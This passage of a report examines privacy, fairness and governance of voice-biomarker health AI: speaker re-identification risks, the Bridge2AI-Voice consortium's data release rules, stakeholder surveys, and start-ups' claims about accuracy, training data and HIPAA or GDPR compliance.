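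|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12,800 | 0.368 | 0.380 |
| Large census area | 2,583 | 0.368 | 0.419 |
| Smaller census area | 540 | 0.368 | 0.493 |
| Smallest census area | 123 | 0.370 | 0.585 |
| Smallest census area, and that the person lives alone | 24 | 0.378 | 0.718 |

With the voice alone, the attacker did barely better than chance, and a tester would have judged the recordings safe. The attacker re-identified more speakers from the same recordings after learning their neighbourhood and household size. Knowing the location of only one speaker in ten raised the overall re-identification rate. This extra information helped less when the attacker had a lot of speech, because the voice was then distinctive enough by itself.

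The figure of 0.718 is specific to this artificial setting, in which every location is correct and unrelated to accent. Singling someone out also doesn't by itself reveal their name. The general pattern should hold for other details that narrow the pool, such as age and diagnosis in a medical dataset.

### Unequal protection and unequal accuracy

Anonymisation may protect some groups less than others. In *VOXANON*, Dufour, Magron and Rouvier (2026) built a test set of celebrity recordings balanced by gender, age, accent and pitch. With one of the three anonymisers, the equal error rate ranged, depending on the attacker, from 12 to 20 per cent for speakers with American accents and from 24 to 29 per cent for those with English accents. The Americans were the least protected of the four accent groups against all four attackers. Differences between men and women were much smaller. Each accent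 group had only 12 or 13 test speakers, so a few unusual voices could account for much of the gap.

That is a difference in privacy. The ethics papers also raise the concern that a model that detects illness may work better for one sex, accent or language than for another, but none of these experiments tested this. The non-native English speaker whom Bensoussan's model misclassified as a paralysis patient is an example of how such a gap could arise, but one case isn't enough to estimate its size.

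To measure it, researchers would compare the shares of ill people and of healthy people that the model classifies correctly, in groups that differ in language but not in disease, severity or recording conditions. Existing data make this difficult. In the collection that Muller and colleagues assembled, all 106 Spanish speakers with dysarthria have Parkinson's disease, while all 75 Mandarin speakers and all 20 Tamil speakers have cerebral palsy. If a model did worse in Tamil than in Spanish, the cause could be the language or the illness. Only 15 of the 61 datasets rate severity, and there is no known valid way to convert between their scales.

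Bridge2AI-Voice avoids some of this by using one protocol at all its sites, but it has few speakers of other languages. If a model gave the right answer for 18 of the 23 adults who completed the tasks in Spanish, its accuracy would be 78 per cent. With so few people, the true figure could plausibly lie between 58 and 90 per cent. Their 783 recordings do not help much, because they come from only 23 people. Researchers can therefore use the current release to detect a very large gap in accuracy for Spanish speakers, but not a moderate one.

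### The consortium's release rules

Bridge2AI-Voice protects participants mainly by limiting what it releases and to whom. Ordinary users get no audio. According to Bensoussan and colleagues, they receive spectrograms, pitch, loudness, estimated movements of the tongue and lips, and automatic transcripts, along with diagnoses and questionnaire answers. The consortium withholds speaker embeddings because they make speakers easy to identify. It also drops every second frame of the spectrograms, which cuts a five-second vowel from 100,000 numbers to about 50,000.

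The consortium treats recordings of free speech and open answers, about 25 of the 190 hours, more strictly. It releases measures such as pitch and loudness for these recordings, but no spectrograms or transcripts, pending further review. The caution seems justified, since software still misses some personal details in speech. Cui and colleagues tested their software on calls to a crisis hotline, where it had to find names, addresses and telephone numbers. It scored 0.86 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms.

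The consortium also removes calendar dates, identifies its five sites only by letter, reports location no more precisely than state or province, and merges some rare answers. Many people in a province could match a participant's record, but a rare diagnosis can greatly reduce that number. The 2026 version added Huntington's disease, and users can see a participant's age in years and, for Canadians, household income.

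Withholding the embeddings does not stop users from computing their own. One of the recognition models in the per-speaker study by Dufour and colleagues uses Mel features, which describe sound energy in frequency bands spaced roughly to match human hearing. The consortium releases Mel spectrograms, which contain much the same information. The missing frames should make an attack harder, but how much harder is unknown. The dataset's documentation describes the data as "considered low risk" and gives no measured re-identification rate.

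Contracts are meant to cover the risks that remain after the technical measures. Users need credentials from PhysioNet and must sign an agreement. The one for version 1.1, PhysioNet's *Bridge2AI Voice Registered Access Agreement*, allows both commercial and academic research. It forbids attempts to re-identify or contact participants, and uses likely to harm or stigmatise them or their communities. Outside collaborators must sign before they receive the data, and users must report any suspected re-identification immediately. The terms probably do not forbid inferring marital status, because that does not identify anyone.

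Raw audio is harder to get. PhysioNet's *Raw Audio Data Access for Bridge2AI Voice Adult Cohort is via Synapse* (2026) directs applicants to the access committee, which Bélisle-Pipon chairs, and requires their institution to sign off. The rules are stricter still for children's data. PhysioNet's *Raw Audio Data Access for Bridge2AI Voice Pediatric Cohort is via Synapse* (2026) restricts even the derived features to non-commercial research.

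An agreement binds only the people who sign it, and a user who matches voices in private is hard to detect. Recalling data is also difficult. Version 2.0 removed spectrograms of free speech, but earlier users could already have downloaded them. Version 4.0 left out 19 earlier participants, for reasons that include changes in consent. Under the version 1.1 agreement, the consortium can tell users to destroy their copies, but it has to trust them to do it.

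### Synthetic recordings

Another option is to share synthetic recordings, whose speakers do not exist. Bradley Malin of Vanderbilt University, who worked on the Mayo Clinic experiment, gave a keynote at the consortium's 2025 symposium called "How Synthetic Data Can (and Cannot) Help Privacy in Voice Datasets". Salvi Cruz and colleagues summarize the talk without giving measurements. They write that he covered the promise and limits of synthetic data, and that the personal nature of voice calls for careful consent and governance.

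Developers make synthetic voice data by training a generator on real recordings and having it produce new ones. The new recordings are less private the more closely they resemble the voices in the training set. Models can memorise their training data, so before Muller and colleagues release any model trained on their collection, they require a test of whether outsiders can extract the original recordings from it.

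Small groups are again the hardest case. If a group has only one member in the dataset, a generator can reproduce her voice closely, which exposes her to re-identification, or blend it with other speakers' voices, which loses what was distinctive about her group. It cannot add the variety of group members who were never recorded. Muller and colleagues leave synthetic speakers out of their totals because each one is based on someone they have already counted.

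### Standard recording protocols

Differences in recording can make a model look biased or hide actual bias. In the review *Master protocols in vocal biomarker development to reduce variability*, Kalia, Boyer and colleagues (2025) looked for a master protocol, a single set of rules for recording, processing and validating voices across many diseases. They found 21 relevant articles in PubMed, a medical database. Seven proposed parts of a protocol, but none proposed a complete one. Bélisle-Pipon is the fourth of the review's five authors.

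The review cites an analysis of 17,298 voice samples in which compression formats such as MP3 distorted jitter, a measure that depends on tiny differences in timing. If a clinic that serves mostly immigrants saved compressed files and another clinic did not, a model could appear to work badly for immigrants when the cause was the file format.

Kalia and colleagues recommend borrowing a three-part framework from other digital measurements. Engineers check that the microphone captures sound faithfully, engineers and clinicians together check that the software extracts a voice feature reliably, and clinicians check that the feature tracks health. They quote an earlier review which found that no speech measure had been fully evaluated on all three. Their own search covered one database and was not systematic, so it could have missed a protocol published elsewhere. Since then, 24 experts have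 produced a first consensus framework and definitions, according to Luxembourg Institute of Health's *Predicting disease through voice recordings and AI*.

A protocol cannot make up for speakers who were never recruited, and it also weakens privacy. In the Mayo Clinic experiment, held vowels were easy to match with each other but nearly useless for matching against other kinds of speech. If every project records the same vowel, each dataset can help an attacker identify people in the others. Muller and colleagues report that one such dataset, of held vowels and repeated syllables from people with ALS, is already available to researchers who accept its terms.

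## Surveys of stakeholders and studies of company websites

Bélisle-Pipon and his colleagues have done small studies of what people would accept in return for a better diagnosis and what companies tell the people they record. They surveyed people connected with the field and read start-ups' websites. Engineers can measure how easily a voice identifies its owner, but they can't answer these questions with such measurements.

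### The 2024 survey

*Stakeholder perspectives on ethical and trustworthy voice AI in health care* (Bélisle-Pipon, Powell and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a questionnaire that the consortium's ethicists gave to attendees of its 2023 Voice AI Symposium. The 27 respondents were voice AI experts, clinicians, scholars, patients, trainees and policy-makers. They rated statements, ranked items and answered open questions about ethical priorities, data sourcing, synthetic voices and trust.

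Yuhan and colleagues report that participants gave priority to privacy and informed consent, and repeatedly asked developers to involve affected communities early. In their conclusion, which The Hastings Center quotes, the researchers add transparency, fairness, inclusivity and user trust. Hardly anyone would object to any of these, so the order of priority is more informative than the list.

A sample like this is useful for finding out what views exist. An objection that no researcher had thought of is worth knowing about even if only one patient raises it. But the survey is poor evidence of how common any view is. If 14 of the 27 had ranked privacy first, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 34 to 69 per cent, even if they were a random sample of everyone with a stake in voice AI. These participants also selected themselves, first by going to a symposium on voice AI and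 then by filling in the form. People who think nobody should build such tools had little reason to attend. With only 27 people across six kinds of participant, the survey can't reliably show whether patients and developers want different things.

### "Ethically sourced" data

The phrase "ethically sourced" is familiar from goods such as coffee and diamonds, whose buyers want to know whether anyone was exploited in producing them. For voice recordings, it raises questions about how developers found the speakers, what they told them, whether they paid them and who will benefit.

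Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues list "an initial definition" of ethically sourced voice data among the survey's main results, while Yuhan and colleagues say participants in the same survey could not converge on a shared definition. Both can be true, since researchers could put together a definition from differing answers, but it would be their synthesis rather than a standard the participants agreed on.

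The disagreement may be the survey's most useful finding. The respondents were interested enough to attend a symposium on the subject, and the general public would probably find it no easier to agree. The disagreement also affects the consortium, whose members describe their datasets as ethically sourced. Until the term has a settled meaning, any company can use it too. Nebeker, Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues, including Yracheta and Malin, continued work on the term in *Ethical sourcing in the context of health data supply chain management* (2025).

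### Voice AI in mental health care

Zoha Khawaja, a health sciences researcher at Simon Fraser University and a member of the consortium, wrote her 2025 thesis on voice-based apps for mental health. She surveyed 13 people, including clinicians, ethicists and patients, over several rounds, according to *Pressing need for ethical and regulatory oversight of therapeutic voice AI* (Stubbs, 2025), an article from the university's news service.

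The article gives its results as percentages, which make the panel of 13 sound larger than it was. Ten panellists (77 per cent) supported using voice AI to improve patients' outcomes, and 12 (92 per cent) wanted healthcare or governmental organisations to set up its governance, so at least nine held both views. The share who would hold practitioners accountable for harm from voice AI tools was 83 per cent, which matches 10 people out of 12 but no number out of 13, so one panellist probably skipped the question or had dropped out.

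Surveys in rounds often follow the Delphi method, in which panellists see a summary of everyone's answers and can then revise their own. This tends to bring opinions together, so high agreement at the end is partly a product of the method. At a conference in July 2024, Lear, Rouleau and colleagues, including Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon, proposed a Delphi study of voice-based mental health chatbots in *What does your voice reveal about you?* However, the university's article does not mention Bélisle-Pipon or name a supervisor, so the thesis's results are best treated as Khawaja's alone.

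She is more cautious about accountability than her panel. She argues that clinicians are already overburdened and that it is unrealistic to expect them to bear ultimate responsibility for the technology. She thinks developers, regulators and healthcare providers should share it. The panel's answer is compatible with this, since people can hold both a doctor and the manufacturer accountable.

Khawaja's main worry is therapeutic misconception. The term comes from research ethics, where it describes trial participants who believe that the researchers chose their treatment because it was best for them, when the purpose of the trial is to find out whether the treatment works. *Your robot therapist is not your therapist* (Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon, 2023) extended the idea to people who overestimate what a mental health chatbot can do for them and underestimate its limits.

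They illustrate it with an imaginary patient, Jane, who travels about two hours to see her therapist each week and then loses her job. The therapist suggests a $10-a-month chatbot that will track Jane's mood and send weekly reports. Jane feels better for a while and tells the chatbot things she never told the therapist. When she later mentions suicidal thoughts, the chatbot offers exercises, reading and hotline numbers, and alerts the therapist, who calls her. The software works as designed, but Jane is disappointed because she had come to expect the care she used to get in person.

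Marketing can encourage the same mistake. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon looked at the website of Woebot, a therapy-style chatbot. It stated that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not evaluated Woebot and that the chatbot should not replace clinical care, but it also offered "therapeutic solutions" and said that traditional care is not always available. They noted in *Your AI therapist is not your therapist*, an article in The Conversation, that neither the FDA nor Health Canada had approved such chatbots as medical devices.

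A company that claims its voice app can diagnose depression is selling a medical device and needs evidence that it works. If the app offers a score for "mental fitness" instead, the company can present it as a wellness product, which regulators check far less strictly. Khawaja warns that such apps can also avoid privacy protections. Users may see little difference between the two claims, and someone with untreated depression could take a good score as a reason not to see a doctor.

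### What start-ups put on their websites

The consortium's *Voice as a Biomarker in Health-Tech* (Evangelista, Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues, 2024) identified 27 voice-biomarker start-ups through searches of Google and social media. Twenty-four of them had raised a total of about $179 million. The 27 had produced 194 publications, 128 of them peer reviewed. The search left out large technology companies and firms without English-language material.

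Blatter and colleagues worked with Evangelista's team to select 25 start-ups for a closer reading. They saved 60 web pages, one to seven per company, nearly all in February and March 2023. They found one company a year later and retrieved the February 2023 version of its site from an internet archive. They drew the themes from the text rather than from a preset list, then went through all the pages again with the finished list. The table gives the number of start-ups whose pages contained each theme.

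| Theme | Start-ups out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Ease of use or speed | 19 |
| Better than existing methods | 16 |
| Low cost | 15 |
| Accuracy | 13 |
| Security of users' data | 11 |
| Objectivity | 9 |
| Voice AI as the new standard of care | 8 |
| Any mention of the data used for training | 8 |
| Compliance with HIPAA or GDPR | 6 |
| How skewed training data causes bias | 1 |

The paper's title, "Voice is the new blood", is a slogan from one start-up's home page. Another company promised to "empower patients to diagnose and manage respiratory disease", which is a medical claim on an ordinary reading.

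Accuracy claims are hard to interpret without knowing who was tested. One company advertised "up to 92% accuracy" for COVID-19 or Parkinson's disease. If 8 per cent of the people in a test had Parkinson's disease, a program that labelled everyone healthy would also be 92 per cent accurate. Blatter and colleagues point out that the company did not say on its site which group of people the figure came from or what standard it had compared its results with.

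Seventeen of the 25 start-ups wrote nothing about their training data. Most of the other eight described theirs with a few words of praise, such as "diverse" or "robust", or with very large numbers. One claimed almost 400 million sound samples from "almost every country and every socio-demographic segment", which no reader could check. Only one company explained how it had collected its data. Psychiatrists at six hospitals had diagnosed and recruited the patients, who held vowel sounds, counted, read a passage and answered open questions. The collection had grown to more than 43,000 audio sessions.

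### Explaining the silence about training data

Blatter and colleagues call this silence "opacity by necessity". They argue that without agreed standards for collecting voice data, a start-up has nothing to measure its dataset against, and publishing the details invites criticism. No law requires disclosure, and investors do not reward it. They cite research finding that peer-reviewed publications made no difference to health companies' valuations. They conclude that the companies are responding to pressures they cannot control and are not trying to mislead anyone.

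The website text is consistent with this explanation but cannot prove it. A company might also keep quiet because its data are poor, because it bought them from someone else, or because its web designer thought visitors wouldn't be interested. Blatter and colleagues acknowledge that they are interpreting the companies' motives, and they recommend interviews. For the same reason, the text can't support their conclusion that the companies have no intention to mislead.

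The accuracy claims weaken the part of the explanation that rests on missing standards. Sites could quote an accuracy figure without saying how the company had measured it, yet 13 start-ups advertised accuracy and only eight mentioned training data. The argument about incentives fits this difference better, since a high percentage helps to sell a product, while describing the speakers in the training data mostly helps critics.

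The researchers may also have missed some disclosures because they left out blog posts and linked scientific papers. Evangelista counted 128 peer-reviewed articles published by start-ups in this field, so a company that wrote nothing about its data on its home page may have described them in a journal. The omission still matters because a patient choosing an app is unlikely to read the journal, but it does not prove that the company kept the information secret.

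Bélisle-Pipon has since emphasized regulation more. In a 2026 editorial, he and his colleagues describe the website study as a warning about "stealth research", meaning medical products developed without published evidence. The term comes from a 2015 article about Theranos, a blood-testing company that later collapsed in scandal. Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues argue that regulators should deal with exaggerated claims before a product is in use.

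### What a claim of HIPAA or GDPR compliance means

Gallois and colleagues read the privacy policies, terms of use and compliance statements of 27 start-ups. Most referred to compliance with data protection laws such as HIPAA or the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Blatter and colleagues had found such claims at only six of 25, probably because they concentrated on pages describing the company and its products rather than on legal documents.

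Only a few of the 27 had a privacy policy that was transparent, comprehensive and specific to the product. Specificity matters because a general policy may cover cookies and contact forms but not what happens to a recording. *An Analysis of Privacy Issues and Policies of eHealth Apps* found similar shortcomings in a study of 276 health apps. Most of their privacy policies were complex and took more than 15 minutes to read.

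HIPAA applies to healthcare providers, insurers and the contractors that handle data for them. It normally covers a voice tool that a hospital uses on its patients, but usually not a wellness app that someone downloads at home. A company that calls such an app "HIPAA compliant" may be describing how it stores data, without the user having any rights under the law. The US government does not certify companies as compliant, so the phrase is the company's own assessment.

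The rules on de-identification are also unclear about voice recordings. Under HIPAA's "Safe Harbor" method, an organisation must remove 18 kinds of identifier, including voiceprints, before it can treat data as de-identified. The list does not mention ordinary recordings, so it is arguable whether an organisation must also remove a recording from which software could make a voiceprint.

The GDPR covers more companies because it applies to personal data, not only to data that the health system holds. It gives biometric data special protection when it is used to identify a person. This protection may not apply to a company that analyses a voice for signs of depression, because the company has a different purpose. However, the GDPR separately protects data concerning health, which should cover an inferred illness.

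A speaker's rights can depend on where they live and who made the recording. According to *Recommendations for Successful Implementation of the Use of Vocal Biomarkers*, a paper on remote monitoring of COVID-19, US federal and state laws do not protect people equally, and developers should obtain explicit consent before collecting voice recordings. Malo and colleagues also list unclear regulation and conflicts between jurisdictions among the main legal problems.

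Compliance with either law does not show that a product works, or that it works equally well for different groups of speakers. It also meets only some of the stakeholders' demands. The symposium participants put privacy and consent first. Eleven of the 25 websites mentioned security, which keeps outsiders away from the recordings, but privacy also depends on what the company itself does with them. Twelve of Khawaja's 13 panellists wanted health or government bodies to set up the oversight, which a company's statement about its own compliance does not provide.

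Gallois and colleagues think clearer communication would help companies win trust and grow. But the other website study, which also has Bélisle-Pipon as last author, found no sign that investors reward transparency. If the companies gain nothing from disclosure, good advice is unlikely to change what they publish, and a legal requirement might be necessary.

### Interviews with the companies

Yuhan and colleagues then interviewed representatives of 11 start-ups about practices that websites rarely describe. The interviews took place between February and May 2025 and lasted up to half an hour each.

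Nine of the 11 companies had obtained some form of independent ethics review, one of them in only some of the countries where it worked. The other two had sought none. One of those two screened workers' mental health using recordings that were a mandatory part of an occupational health check. Its founder did not know what an ethics review board was. The company described a one-page consent notice, but such a notice means little if employees cannot refuse.

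Several start-ups had recorded people in low- and middle-income countries for products intended mainly for richer ones. The study counts four such companies in its text but five in its table. One reported about 50,000 participants in India and 10,000 across four African countries, compared with fewer than 1,000 in Europe. Another said it paid participants in India a few dollars a day and people in the United States a lot more. Anyone trying to define ethically sourced data would have to decide whether these practices are fair. Collecting data in one country for use in another is also a scientific risk, because a model trained on speakers in India may not work as well on Canadians.

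One company had stopped operating after it failed to raise money. It still held recordings of psychiatric patients, and the consent forms had been written on the assumption that the company would be there to look after the recordings. None of the interviewees described a plan for their company's recordings if it closed.

The interviews partly support the argument about incentives. One representative said that if a company shares its data, it could be partly blamed for a leak, and others could overtake its research. These risks explain why a company would refuse to hand over recordings, but describing the recordings is much less risky. A company could publish the number of speakers, their ages, their languages and the type of microphone without releasing any audio.

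The interviews also show that companies have more choice than the word "necessity" implies. A French start-up could legally have treated taking part as consent, but it asked patients to read a leaflet and tick a box. A British one let participants agree to each use of their data separately and released some of its data. Yuhan and colleagues base their recommendations for start-ups on practices that at least one of the 11 companies already follows.

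They argue that the patterns probably hold across the field because three studies with different methods (their own, the website analysis by Blatter's team and the literature review) reached compatible conclusions. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because all three studies come from the same consortium, and the interviews and the website analysis both drew on the consortium's search for start-ups. The 16 companies that never replied to the interview request may also have worse practices than the 11 that did. Since the interviewees were anonymous, readers cannot check whether a company's answers match its website.

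### A company's case for proprietary technology

In *Bridging AI innovation and healthcare*, Krautz, Langner and colleagues (2025) give a company's view. Most of them work for PeakProfiling, a Berlin firm that analyses voices with methods from musicology, such as the study of rhythm and melody. The paper appeared in the same journal as the website study, five weeks later. Although it was not written as a reply to that study, the 2026 editorial presents it as "a counterpoint and solution".

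Krautz and colleagues blame the field's slow progress largely on small studies. They report that nearly 94 per cent of published studies on depression had fewer than 100 participants. They propose to work at a larger scale, with contracts covering more than 400 European clinics and a trial in two countries that is meant to include at least 10,000 patients. They also defend proprietary technology, arguing that standard open-source tools measure too few features of the voice. They support formal certification, which would provide an outside check that website claims lack. In July 2025 the company was seeking European clearance for software that detects ADHD.

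Much of this was still a plan. The company was collecting data at several dozen clinics, and its evidence on depression came from a paper still in preparation. The paper's main result was a score of 0.80, meaning the software would rate a randomly chosen depressed person above a randomly chosen person without depression 80 per cent of the time. Krautz and colleagues also describe voice as potentially independent of language, geography and age, whereas Yuhan's group thinks the influence of language and accent is poorly understood.

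The editorial proposes that developers publish model and data cards, which are short standard descriptions of a model and of the people whose recordings were used to build it, including their languages and demographics. A company could publish a data card without revealing its algorithm, so protecting proprietary technology is not a reason to withhold a description of the speakers.
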